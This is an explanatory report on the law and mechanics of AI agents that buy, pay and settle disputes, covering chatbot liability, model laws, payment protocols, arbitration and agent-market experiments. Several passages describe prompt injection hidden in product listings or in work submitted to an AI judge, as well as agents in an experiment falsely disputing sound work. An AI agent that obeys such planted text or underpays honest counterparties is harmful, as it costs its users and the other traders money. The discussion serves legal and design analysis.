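Companies are also responsible for what their own systems tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused his claim.

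Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

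Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care over its information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract for cheaper tickets. The ruling is also limited by the requirement of reasonable reliance, which a customer who talks a car dealer's chatbot into "selling" a new car for $1 would have trouble proving. A grant applicant who missed a deadline because the foundation's chatbot gave the wrong date would have a better argument for reliance, but might struggle to prove a financial loss, as the application could have failed anyway.

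Later decisions have also attributed an agent's actions to a person. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the shopping assistant as its user's tool, though it was applying hacking laws, not contract law. California also bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Neither settles whether users are bound when an agent agrees to terms they would have refused.

### Surprises under the UN's model law

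The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, dealt with that problem directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. It published the text with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, perhaps by accepting a marketplace's rules. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't need to have known about each step, and a surprising result doesn't by itself prevent attribution.

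When a shop's own assistant takes a customer's order, both sides are using the same system. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, suggest attributing each of the system's actions to the party who would normally take that kind of action. On that view, the order would be the customer's and a discount offer would be the shop's.

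Under the optional article 8, the other party can't rely on an unexpected action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose Ben's agent orders 1,100 lamps for a one-bedroom flat. The shop has his address and his previous order, for a single lamp, so it should realise that the order is a mistake, and Ben could probably escape the contract. If the agent orders 11, the shop might suppose that he is furnishing a café. Ben would then probably have to pay, even if the order surprised him.

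Article 8 also covers third-party interference, which would include prompt injection. If the shop hid text in its listing to make agents order more lamps, it would know that Ben didn't expect the result. If a stranger planted the text on a review site, an honest shop wouldn't know about it, and Ben would bear the loss.

Some drafters of the model law thought article 8 was unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with a country's existing law of mistake, so the drafters let each country choose whether to adopt it. They also considered giving guidance on how to infer what a user intended or knew from how a system was designed and operated, but left that to judges, who will face the same difficulty as in *Quoine*.

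### More protection for consumers

The European Law Institute (ELI), an association that drafts proposals for European law, goes further for consumers. Its members adopted model rules on AI assistants in April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). These rules aren't binding either, and they cover both the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and the purchases the assistant makes.

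The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main protections. Article 6 requires suppliers to keep the consumer in control, for example by having the assistant ask for confirmation or let the consumer object. Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant acts in ways its user could not reasonably expect. Suppliers also have duties over conflicts of interest and must warn users about problematic traders they become aware of.

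At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant, and that suppliers might face too much liability. She also doubted that calling assistants "tools" avoids the law on human agents, since the rules give assistants several agent-like features. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought some provisions might be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

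Tang's concern is stronger for a machine built to order than for a lamp. A shop that can resell the lamp loses little by taking it back, and EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases from traders within 14 days without giving a reason. Basing the seller's position on what it knew, as UNCITRAL does, makes more sense when undoing the sale would cost the seller a lot of money.

Businesses can settle these questions by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI) and UNCITRAL are drafting standard terms for that purpose, in a project that runs until March 2027 (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). The May 2026 working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, which the ELI has not approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the limits in the contract, an action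 the parties couldn't reasonably expect, or an action that departs from the user's settings.

The choice matters if, for example, a factory tells its agent to buy steel for under $900 a tonne and the agent pays $899 on the day the market price falls to $500. The purchase is within the factory's settings, but it might be one that nobody could reasonably expect. The draft also offers several options for the consequences, from releasing the user automatically to releasing them only if they object promptly. A duty to object promptly stops a buyer from waiting to see whether the price of steel recovers, but it works only if somebody checks what the agent bought.

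### Paying without a person at the screen

The main purpose of payment rules is to stop fraud. When customers pay online in the EU, their banks usually have to apply strong customer authentication, which requires two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The UK has similar requirements.

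For online payments, the customer also has to see the payee and the amount, and the approval works only for that combination. If a criminal changes a €65 payment to a bicycle shop into a €650 payment to their own account, the approval fails. This assumes that the customer knows both details when approving, but someone who tells an agent on Monday to find a bicycle by Friday doesn't yet know the seller or the price.

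One solution is to ask the user to approve the payment at the end, which gives up some of the convenience. Another is to authenticate the user once and let a known business collect later payments, as with a subscription. That suits a standing order for detergent, or the UK's agentic donation to Trussell, where the donor knew the payee in advance, but it's harder to apply to a bicycle from a seller the agent hasn't found yet. Banks may also skip authentication for online payments up to €30, within limits on the number or total value of payments.

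If a user gives the agent their password and lets it read the codes on their phone, the bank will have evidence only that someone with the right credentials approved the payment. The user would also find the payment difficult to dispute. Under US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment by someone to whom the customer gave their card or login generally counts as authorised until the customer tells the bank that person is no longer allowed to use it. Regulators wrote that rule about people, and how it applies to software is less clear.

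### Google's protocol, step by step

Newer payment schemes try to record the user's consent in a form that others can check. They use digital signatures, which a person makes with a secret key, usually stored on their phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed a document and that nobody has changed it since.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies. It calls its signed records "mandates". In the version Google first published, a purchase without the user present works roughly as follows:

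1. The user asks for a bicycle under $100. The agent writes down its understanding of the request, including the price limit and an expiry date.
2. The user checks this record and signs it on their phone. It becomes an *intent mandate*.
3. The agent shows the mandate to sellers and looks for a match.
4. A seller replies with a specific bicycle, a price and refund terms, and signs the offer so that it can't later deny having made it.
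5. If the offer fits the mandate, the agent accepts. A seller who isn't sure that it fits can insist that the user come back and confirm.
6. The user's wallet provider supplies a payment credential, such as a substitute for the card number.
7. A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and that the user wasn't present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it, or ask the user to confirm.

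If the user is present, they see and sign the seller's final offer instead, producing a *cart mandate*. This fits the European rules better, since the user knows the payee and the amount. A signed intent mandate is better evidence than a chat log that only the agent's supplier holds, but European banks would still need a legal basis to accept it in place of the usual approval.

The signature proves that the user's key approved a particular text, but not that the user read it carefully or meant to include a broken bicycle when they asked for "a bicycle". The record also depends on the agent's summary of the request, so a user who asks for "something my daughter can ride to school on Monday" should check that the text includes the bicycle's condition and the delivery date.

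Showing the mandate to sellers also reveals the buyer's budget, which sellers' agents exploited in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A better design would let the agent prove that a price is within the budget without revealing it.

### Card networks and stablecoins

Visa and Mastercard both launched schemes for payments by AI agents in 2025, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. In each, the network replaces the card number with a token that it can restrict to one agent, one shop or a maximum amount. A thief can do much less with a stolen token than with a stolen card number. The bank can also see which agent is paying.

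In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a protocol for payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. An agent requests a web page or a service, and the server replies with a price and an address. The agent signs a transfer for that amount to the address, and the server delivers once it or an intermediary has checked the payment. The protocol suits purchases of a few cents, such as a single data query, because it requires no account or card.

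| Scheme | What the signature or token covers | What it shows about the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's instructions, or the seller's final offer | What the user asked for, if the text is accurate |
| Card-network schemes | An agent's permission to use a card within limits | That the user allowed this agent to spend, and how much |
| x402 | A transfer of an exact sum to an exact address | Nothing beyond the transfer, unless the agent keeps another record |

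The schemes can work together, because AP2 records consent and leaves the movement of money to cards, bank transfers or stablecoins. If something goes wrong, a bank can reverse a card payment, but x402 on its own has no equivalent. A signature from the agent's wallet may show only that the agent decided to pay, not that the user agreed.

### A broken bicycle for $65

Suppose a user in Massachusetts authorises an agent to buy "a bicycle under $100", and it buys a broken one from a stranger's agent for $65, much as happened in Anthropic's office market. Under section 14 of UETA, the two agents can form a contract even though neither person saw the deal. Under section 9, the purchase is the user's act if the seller can prove that the agent was working for the user, and the user's signed mandate is good evidence of that.

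Section 10's protection for errors doesn't apply, because the user made no error while dealing with the seller's software. That leaves the law of mistake, where the result depends on what the seller wrote and knew.

| What happened | Does the contract bind the user? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller listed the bicycle as broken, and the mandate was for "a bicycle under $100" | Probably yes, since some people buy bicycles to repair | The listing and the mandate |
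| The seller listed it as broken, but had received a mandate for one "ready to ride" | The user can probably cancel, because the seller had reason to know of the mistake | Proof that the seller's agent received the mandate |
| The seller described it as working | Yes at first, but the user has a claim against the seller for the false description | The listing and the bicycle's condition on delivery |
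| The seller hid text in the listing telling agents to ignore the damage | The user can probably cancel, because the seller caused the mistake | The page exactly as the agent received it |

Under UNCITRAL's article 8, the results would probably be similar. The user in the first row could argue that nobody expects a bicycle that doesn't work, but the seller would also need to have known. If the seller were a shop, that argument might release the user under the ELI's consumer rules. Those rules wouldn't help against a private seller, because they cover contracts between consumers and businesses.

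The payment is easier to judge because the user had authorised up to $100 for a bicycle and the agent spent $65 on one. The bank can therefore show that the payment was within the mandate. The user's complaint is about the bicycle, so it belongs in a dispute over the goods.

If the agent pays $165, the user can show the bank a signed limit of $100, which is strong evidence that the payment was unauthorised. But if the seller never saw the limit, the contract may still bind the user, who could get the money back from the bank but still have to pay the seller. If the seller's agent had received the mandate, the seller could hardly claim to have believed that the user agreed to $165.

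Each of these outcomes depends on records made at the time. Boonen's software would have given the same output for the same input, so experts could reconstruct what it did. A language-model agent run again on the same listing might make a different purchase, so the user needs a copy of the listing, the messages between the agents and the mandate in force at the time. The agent's supplier is likely to hold most of these records, even though the user may want to claim against that supplier because the agent chose a broken bicycle.

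## How are disputes over agents' transactions settled?

The buyer of the broken bicycle may have a good claim and all the records needed to prove it, but someone still has to decide the dispute and return the money. For a small purchase, that can cost more than the item itself.

### Four kinds of dispute

| Dispute | Most useful evidence | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its mandate | The signed mandate in force at the time, the payment record and the agent's log | What the user meant, if the mandate was vague |
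| The goods differ from the description | The listing as the agent received it, and photos taken on delivery | Whether the damage happened before or after delivery |
| The seller did the work, but the buyer withholds payment | The agreed standard, the work itself and the time of delivery | Whether the work meets the standard |
| The two agents understood the terms differently | All the messages between them and the exact terms | Which reading is more reasonable |

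Disputes over mandates are simple when the agent overspends, but harder when it stays within budget. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a traveller who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel for $2,900, the payment is within the mandate, but the traveller may still be unhappy. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* says UK payment rules include no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent is involved in starting a payment. It suggests that businesses keep time-stamped logs of the agent's inputs, outputs and payment orders.

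People leave emails and drafts behind when they make a deal, and can later explain what they understood. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, warns that agents' records may be partial, missing or different on each side. The AAA, a non-profit that runs private dispute hearings, launched the protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. It works as follows:

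1. The seller quotes a fingerprint of its terms, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. Before paying, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and checks that the codes match.
3. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can recompute the code from its copy and compare it with the payment record.

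If the seller later produces terms with an added cancellation charge, the fingerprints won't match. But nobody can recreate lost terms from a fingerprint, so at least one side has to keep a copy. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the seller agreed to the text, which requires a digital signature. The AAA acknowledges in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol doesn't resolve model mistakes or doubts about an agent's authority. The protocol can show which words the agents accepted, but the hotel dispute is about what the traveller wanted.

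### Reversing a card payment

A chargeback begins when a customer complains to the bank that issued their card. If the complaint fits one of the card network's categories, such as "not delivered" or "not as described", the bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can then send evidence and ask for the money again. If the banks still disagree, the card network makes the final decision and charges the loser a fee that can reach hundreds of dollars, so few disputes over small sums get that far.

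Legislation separately covers unauthorised payments. A UK bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50. These rules would help the user whose agent overspent on the $165 bicycle, but the buyer of the broken $65 one would need a chargeback.

Chargebacks work poorly for services, because it is easier for a seller to prove that it delivered a translation than that the translation was good. They also let a dishonest buyer keep the goods and get the money back. If agents start filing complaints for their users, sellers may have many more to answer.

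### Complaints decided online

Many marketplaces run their own online dispute resolution. The buyer fills in a form, the seller replies, and staff or software decide, often within days and without a fee. The marketplace can enforce its decision because it controls the payment or the seller's account. An appeal usually goes to the same marketplace, which may favor whichever party brings it more business.

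Public bodies can also settle disputes online. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada over its chatbot does most of its work online, and its orders can be enforced like a court's. Jake Moffatt, who brought the claim, paid C$125 in fees, which the airline had to reimburse. Fees of that size are reasonable for a claim of several hundred dollars but not for one of C$40.

In *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, Kotecha proposes a standard format that would let agents conduct disputes themselves, get decisions in days and bring very small claims. The format would make it cheaper to file a claim and collect evidence, but someone would still have to judge whether the disputed work was good enough.

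### Arbitration with an AI's first draft

In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private decision instead of going to court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the AAA considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, though the AAA planned to add other types of dispute later in 2026.

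Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties have to opt in. They submit their arguments and evidence, then check the AI's summaries. The AI analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The claimant pays $2,500, which is refunded only if the other side refuses to take part, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. The response and each of the three main submissions are due within ten business days, and the award is due five business days after the parties' comment period ends. If both sides use all their time, the case takes at least nine weeks.

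The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* reports that early results show savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. However, the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The figures therefore probably began as estimates.

Mondaq's article raises three concerns. The human arbitrator may stay close to the AI's draft because it came first, the parties never see that draft or the AI's analysis of the issues, and the AI chooses the arbitrator by unpublished criteria. The rules don't address the first two concerns, but they partly address the third, since the AAA will replace an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

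Neither party can appeal the decision. They have ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical or arithmetical errors, and courts set aside arbitral awards only on narrow grounds. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a losing party argued that an arbitrator had let AI make the decision, but a US court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too much on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator consent to a preliminary AI decision, so they would probably find it harder to challenge an award for its use of AI.

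### Programs that hold the money

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until the parties meet agreed conditions. If a program holds it, the buyer's agent deposits the money, the seller's agent delivers, and the program pays if its test succeeds. If the deadline passes first, the program returns the money. This can take seconds and cost a few cents. Nobody can appeal unless the program names someone to judge disputes, so if the test is badly written, the buyer may pay for nothing or the seller may go unpaid for good work.

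A program can easily check that the right file was delivered if the buyer already has the file's fingerprint, because it only has to compare two codes. It can also check a list of 400 prices for missing rows and compare a sample with the shops' websites. A report on whether to open a shop in Leeds is much harder to check. The program can count the words and the sources, but a useless report could pass both tests.

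IETF's *ADRP* (2026), one author's draft for an internet standard, would have code settle disputes that depend on records. Disputes about whether the work satisfied the buyer would be judged by criteria that both sides had fixed in advance, or go to arbitration if those criteria were missing or vague. An AI judge could assess a written report, but its mistakes would then affect who gets the money, and a seller could hide a prompt injection in the text.

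### Juries paid in tokens

Kleros, a dispute system that runs on a blockchain, has human jurors decide disputes over funds held by escrow programs. People who want to serve lock up some Kleros tokens, and the system picks jurors at random, with better odds for those who lock up more. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the escrow program pays the winning side. Jurors in the majority earn a fee and some of the tokens that the minority loses. Either party can pay to appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so seven jurors would review a decision by three.

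The payments are meant to make jurors vote honestly, because each expects the others to see the same evidence and reach the same conclusion. But a juror earns money for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. A juror who believes the seller, but expects the other two to believe the buyer, does better by voting for the buyer. Small fees also discourage careful reading, and a person with enough tokens could dominate the juries. The program can only redistribute money already in escrow, so a buyer who suffered a larger loss has to seek compensation for the rest elsewhere.

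### Diagon: a market with no judge

Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, used Diagon to see what happens when buyers decide for themselves how much to pay. They placed 25 agents in the market, drawn equally from five model families, with $1 each and one of five sets of skills. The rules were:

- In each round, every agent received two tasks and had to hire others to do them.
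- Agents submitted sealed bids with a price and a plan. The agent that posted the task, the poster, chose a winner by price, plan and reputation. If nobody took the task, its reward rose by 15%.
- The winner did the work, and the poster paid between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. That percentage went on both agents' records.
- Every six rounds, the poorest agent left and a copy of the richest took its place. The copy kept the skills but started without a reputation.

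The main experiment was run three times, for 24 rounds each, and produced 1,957 jobs. The tasks came from existing tests with known answers, so the researchers could score the work independently of the posters. They counted a job as disputed if the poster paid less than 95% of the winning bid, and as falsely disputed if the work had also scored at least half marks.

Posters disputed 42% of the jobs. Most of these disputes were justified, since about 41% of jobs scored below half. Of the 1,161 jobs that scored half or more, posters falsely disputed 14%. Calling all of these disputes false is a little harsh on posters, because paying 90% for work that passes 60% of its tests isn't obviously unfair. The published totals also imply that posters paid nearly full price for roughly one in six failed jobs.

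Posters disputed only 5% of jobs that scored 90% or more. They had the most trouble assessing middling work, which is where a human judge would be most useful. The dispute rate didn't fall as the agents gained experience, and it rose in a longer run of 48 rounds.

Agents with better reputations ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. This is partly by definition, since an agent's reputation was the average share paid in its deals, and a contractor with a high share had earned more. A contractor that a poster wrongly underpaid also got a worse reputation and couldn't appeal. Agents on both sides of false disputes had below-average reputations, so a low score didn't show which side had behaved badly.

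Wealth was more evenly spread in the market than in a comparison group in which agents did their own tasks. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 in the comparison group. Contracts were less evenly spread, at 0.39 against 0.28, because a few agents won many of them. Average wealth was $166 in the market and $50.50 without it. However, a poster collected the full reward for its task even if the contractor failed, whereas an agent working alone earned only in proportion to its score, which averaged 46%. This difference in the rules could explain much of the gap in average wealth.

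Liu and colleagues also changed one rule at a time, though they ran each version only once. When agents could see one another's model family, the share of trade between families fell from 86% to 67%. Telling agents to be honest increased disputes, perhaps because the agents stopped overpaying for bad work.

Diagon at least shows what agents did when their balances were at stake. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have posted a proposal for an escrow-based legal system, but such a post is very weak evidence that agents want one or would obey it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 361,605 Moltbook posts and the software that most of the agents run on. It found that an agent's output depends mainly on its identity file, its instructions and whatever text it has just read, so an owner who wants an agent to campaign for courts can write that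 in the file. The most active 1% of agents also produced 76% of all posts and comments, so a popular idea may come from only a few accounts.

### A $40 job

Suppose one agent pays another $40 for a list of 400 product prices and a two-page summary. The buying agent complains that some prices are wrong and the summary is useless. The table assumes that the agents can use each route and that a token jury costs $5 per juror.

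| Route | Cost of the dispute | Time | Appeal | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeback | Usually free for the buyer, a fee and staff time for the seller | Weeks, or months if the seller contests it | The seller can contest it, and the card network decides last | An honest seller gives up because fighting costs more than $40 |
| Marketplace complaint | Usually free | Days | To the marketplace | Staff can't judge the summary |
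| AI Arbitrator | $2,500 | Nine weeks or more | Clerical errors, or court on narrow grounds | Nobody files a claim |
| Escrow program | A few cents | Seconds | None, unless the program names a judge | It pays for a useless summary |
| Token jury | $15, plus $35 for an appeal | Days or weeks | Either side, to a larger jury | Jurors skim the evidence, and an appeal takes the cost above $40 |

The arbitration fee is more than 60 times the job's $40 price. Even an hour of an ordinary reviewer's time could cost more than the job, so the agents need to limit in advance what they can dispute. They could put $30 in escrow for the prices and $10 for the summary. A program would compare 20 randomly chosen prices with the shops' websites and release the $30 if at least 19 were right. The parties could then disagree only about the $10 for the summary.

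*Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol's documentation similarly recommends checks before payment for large numbers of small transactions, escrow for large commitments and reputation for continuing relationships.

Reputation alone would not adequately protect the buyer. At Diagon's average payment rates, a perfect $40 job would earn the seller $39.20, and a complete failure would still earn $23.72. A seller that did no work could keep collecting that amount until its poor record put buyers off, then start again under a new name.

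A marketplace could make cheating harder with a deposit and occasional human checks, much as some funds for shared projects use human juries to check AI models' judgements. Suppose each job pays $40, a review costs $30 and people check one job in 20. The reviews then add $1.50 to the cost of each job. A seller that delivers nothing gets $40 on 19 jobs out of 20 and loses its deposit on the other, so the deposit has to exceed $760 to make cheating unprofitable. Many honest small sellers couldn't afford that. Checking one job in four would lower that threshold to $120, but the reviews would add $7.50 to the cost of each job.

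## Can AI models and traders decide how a fund for shared projects is divided?

A code library that thousands of companies use for free has no buyer who can check its value, so a fund that wants to support it needs another way to find out what it is worth. Some funds ask the public, and others ask experts. A few have begun to use AI models, or markets in which traders bet on what experts will decide. Several well-documented trials come from the community around Ethereum, a blockchain that relies on a large body of open-source software.

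### Counting donors as well as dollars

Quadratic funding treats many small donations as evidence that a project benefits many people. Donors give to projects they like, and a sponsor tops up the donations from a matching pool. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)²

A hundred donors who give $1 each produce a total of 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. One donor who gives $100 produces a total of $100, so the pool adds nothing. If the matches exceed the pool, the organiser scales them all down.

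The rule gives people a reason to donate when they would otherwise leave it to others. If one of the hundred donors gives $1.21 instead of $1, the sum of the square roots rises from 100 to 100.1, and the total rises from $10,000 to about $10,020. The extra 21 cents brings in about $20, so giving can make sense even for someone who gets only a small part of the project's benefit. Scaling down weakens this effect.

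The formula also rewards a donor who poses as many people. If the single donor of $100 instead sends $1 from each of 100 accounts, the project's total rises from $100 to $10,000. This is called a Sybil attack, and AI agents make it easier to carry out.

Organisers therefore have to check their donors. Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software, used quadratic funding for part of its 24th round, GG24, in October 2025. According to Gitcoin, 1,028 donors gave $29,739 to 55 projects that make tools and infrastructure for Ethereum developers, and those donations guided how a $200,000 matching pool was divided. Donors needed a minimum score from Passport, which assesses whether an account belongs to a unique person. Gitcoin also capped the match at $10,000 per project, according to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, and ten projects reached the cap. One project, EthStaker, received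 $766 in matching money per donor, so a fake account that got past the checks could have been worth hundreds of dollars.

Honest donors also overlook some projects, since they are more likely to know a website they use than the cryptographic library it depends on. In another GG24 round, money clustered around analytics and other visible tools, and reviewers concluded that quadratic funding was worse at finding deeper infrastructure.

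### Deep Funding, step by step

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, conceived Deep Funding, which directs money to the software that other software depends on. He wants AI to be the engine and humans the steering wheel. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes the original version:

1. The organisers map which projects rely on which others. The first map, or dependency graph, had about 40,000 links.
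2. Anyone can enter an AI model that gives each link a weight, meaning the share of a project's credit that belongs to the software it relies on.
3. Human jurors check a random sample by comparing two pieces of software and choosing the one that deserves more credit.
4. The organisers score each model by how well it matches the jurors' answers.
5. The weights from the best model, or a combination of good ones, divide the money across the whole graph.

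A jury would need more than 3,300 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 40,000 links, so the models fill in the links that jurors don't check. Buterin provided $250,000 for the first round, with $170,000 for projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for open-source models. Nearly a third of the money was for modelling, which is easier to justify in an experiment than in a permanent fund.

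In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta proposed replacing the contest with a prediction market. Contestants could enter several models and hope that one did well by luck, and they had to weigh every project, including those they knew nothing about. In a market, traders back their estimates with money and can trade only on projects they understand. They buy and sell tokens that pay out according to the jurors' later scores, so a token's price is a forecast of a score. The fund normally divides its money according to the prices.

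Jurors don't have to examine every project. Traders buy tokens on a project's originality, explained below, with another token. Both tokens are worthless unless jurors assess that project, so a bet on an unexamined project neither wins nor loses. Traders don't know which projects the jurors will examine, so they have a reason to price all of them.

Yeung and colleagues also expect the market to average out erratic judgments. If one juror would score a project at 0.7, another at 0.8 and a third at 0.9, a trader who doesn't know which of them will judge it does best by expecting 0.8. But averaging can't remove a bias that traders can predict. If jurors reliably favour famous projects, traders make money by favouring them too. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities while trading is open.

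### A $350,000 test

GG24 set aside $350,000 for the market version. A model also helped to choose the candidates, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report on the experiment. The operators carried over 44 code repositories from a 2025 trial and collected 201 more through an open call and experts' suggestions. The model that had won the trial picked the top 80 of the 201. The operators then removed inactive projects and those that described themselves as apps, which left 53 of the 80. They also added Deep Funding's own repository, which brought the total to 98 and gave them a project in the mechanism they were running.

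Three kinds of market then decide the payments. The operators illustrate the first two with go-ethereum, a program for running an Ethereum node:

| Market | What traders forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Each project's share of the fund | A weight of 0.1 gives go-ethereum $35,000 |
| Originality | How much of that share the project should keep | A score of 0.8 leaves go-ethereum $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies |
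| Dependencies | How to divide what the project passes on | A dependency with a weight of 0.25 gets $1,750 |

The real weights were much smaller. At the time of the report, go-ethereum had 3.1%, or $10,850, just behind the leader, Foundry, at 3.3%. An equal split would have given each project about $3,570.

### Can a project buy a better score?

Each originality market has an UP token and a DOWN token, which together pay $1. If jurors score a project at 0.8, UP pays 80 cents and DOWN pays 20 cents. Suppose the project tries to keep all its funding by buying UP until UP costs 95 cents and DOWN costs 5 cents. A trader who expects a score of 0.8 buys DOWN for 5 cents because they expect it to pay 20 cents.

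| Token | Price paid | Pays at a score of 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, bought by the project | 95 cents | 80 cents | Loses 15 cents |
| DOWN, bought by the other trader | 5 cents | 20 cents | Gains 15 cents |

The operators argue that this makes the market resistant to manipulation, because other traders earn money by trading against it. They say a project caught inventing donors in a quadratic round, by contrast, loses only its reputation.

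However, the token price also sets the project's funding. Suppose the project pushes the price from 0.8 to 1 by buying 5,000 UP tokens at an average of 90 cents. The tokens pay back 80 cents each, so the project loses $500, but it keeps its full $35,000 share, $7,000 more than before. At that average price, it could buy 70,000 tokens before its losses cancelled out the gain.

It might not have to buy so many if other traders do little to push back. The operators had counted only about $1,500 in trades when they wrote their report. The dependencies would together lose the $7,000, but each would recover only a small part of that by opposing the project, so each might leave the job to the others. David Gasquez, who has taken part in both the contest and the market, warns in notes also titled *Deep Funding* that manipulating the market at the last minute might be worth the cost.

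According to Gitcoin, GG24 allowed an evaluator's judgment to replace the market weight if the organisers suspected manipulation or if prices were very volatile. This safeguard should deal with a sudden jump to 1, but a push from 0.80 to 0.85 would be harder to notice and would still be worth $1,750 to a project with a $35,000 share.

### How consistent were the jurors?

The operators say expert jurors made 700 comparisons between 45 repositories in the trial. Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of the software that later replaced the jurors' original app, reports about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. The public file has 628 rows, and the operators were holding more in reserve.

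Niemerg found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins. Some of the disagreement may reflect different views of what Ethereum needs, but the jurors also had no training and often compared projects they knew only vaguely.

Jurors also had to say how many times more valuable the better project was. The software turns each ratio into a difference between two scores:

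score of A − score of B ≈ log(ratio)

It then finds the scores that best fit all the answers and converts them into weights that add up to 1. Jurors gave a median ratio of 5, but the median ratio in the fitted weights was 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overestimated the differences by a factor of about three.

Disagreement probably accounts for part of this gap, because opposite answers cancel out. Suppose three of five jurors rate A five times as valuable as B, and the other two rate B five times as valuable as A. Averaging the logarithms of their ratings makes A only about 1.4 times as valuable as B, even if every juror answered honestly.

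Extreme answers can greatly change how the fund is divided. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum programs, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for working in that language. After the software reconciled this with the other comparisons, Solidity received about a quarter of the funding. Niemerg couldn't tell whether the juror had intended that result, because the app didn't show how an answer would affect the payments.

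The same jurors' answers could also lead to different payments depending on the formula used to combine them. The market used Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, while the contest kept a formula based on squared errors. In the trial, which used Huber loss, the repository of proposals for improving Ethereum received 30%, according to Gasquez, and jurors found weights of that size unreasonable.

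Gasquez recommends asking jurors only which project is better. The operators worry that this would spread the money too evenly and reward teams that split one project into several repositories. Such splitting would be a Sybil attack by a recipient instead of a donor. But splitting can also hurt a project under the existing rules. The analytics site Grow the Pie keeps its code in three repositories, and none of them qualified for GG24 on its own.

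### What the models learned

In the trial, model builders submitted 30 entries to the contest, and the winner's predictions determined how real money was divided between the projects. Traders also put more than $10,000 into a market on the same jurors' answers. Ten model builders received a subsidy to trade. Five of them made a profit and three made a small loss.

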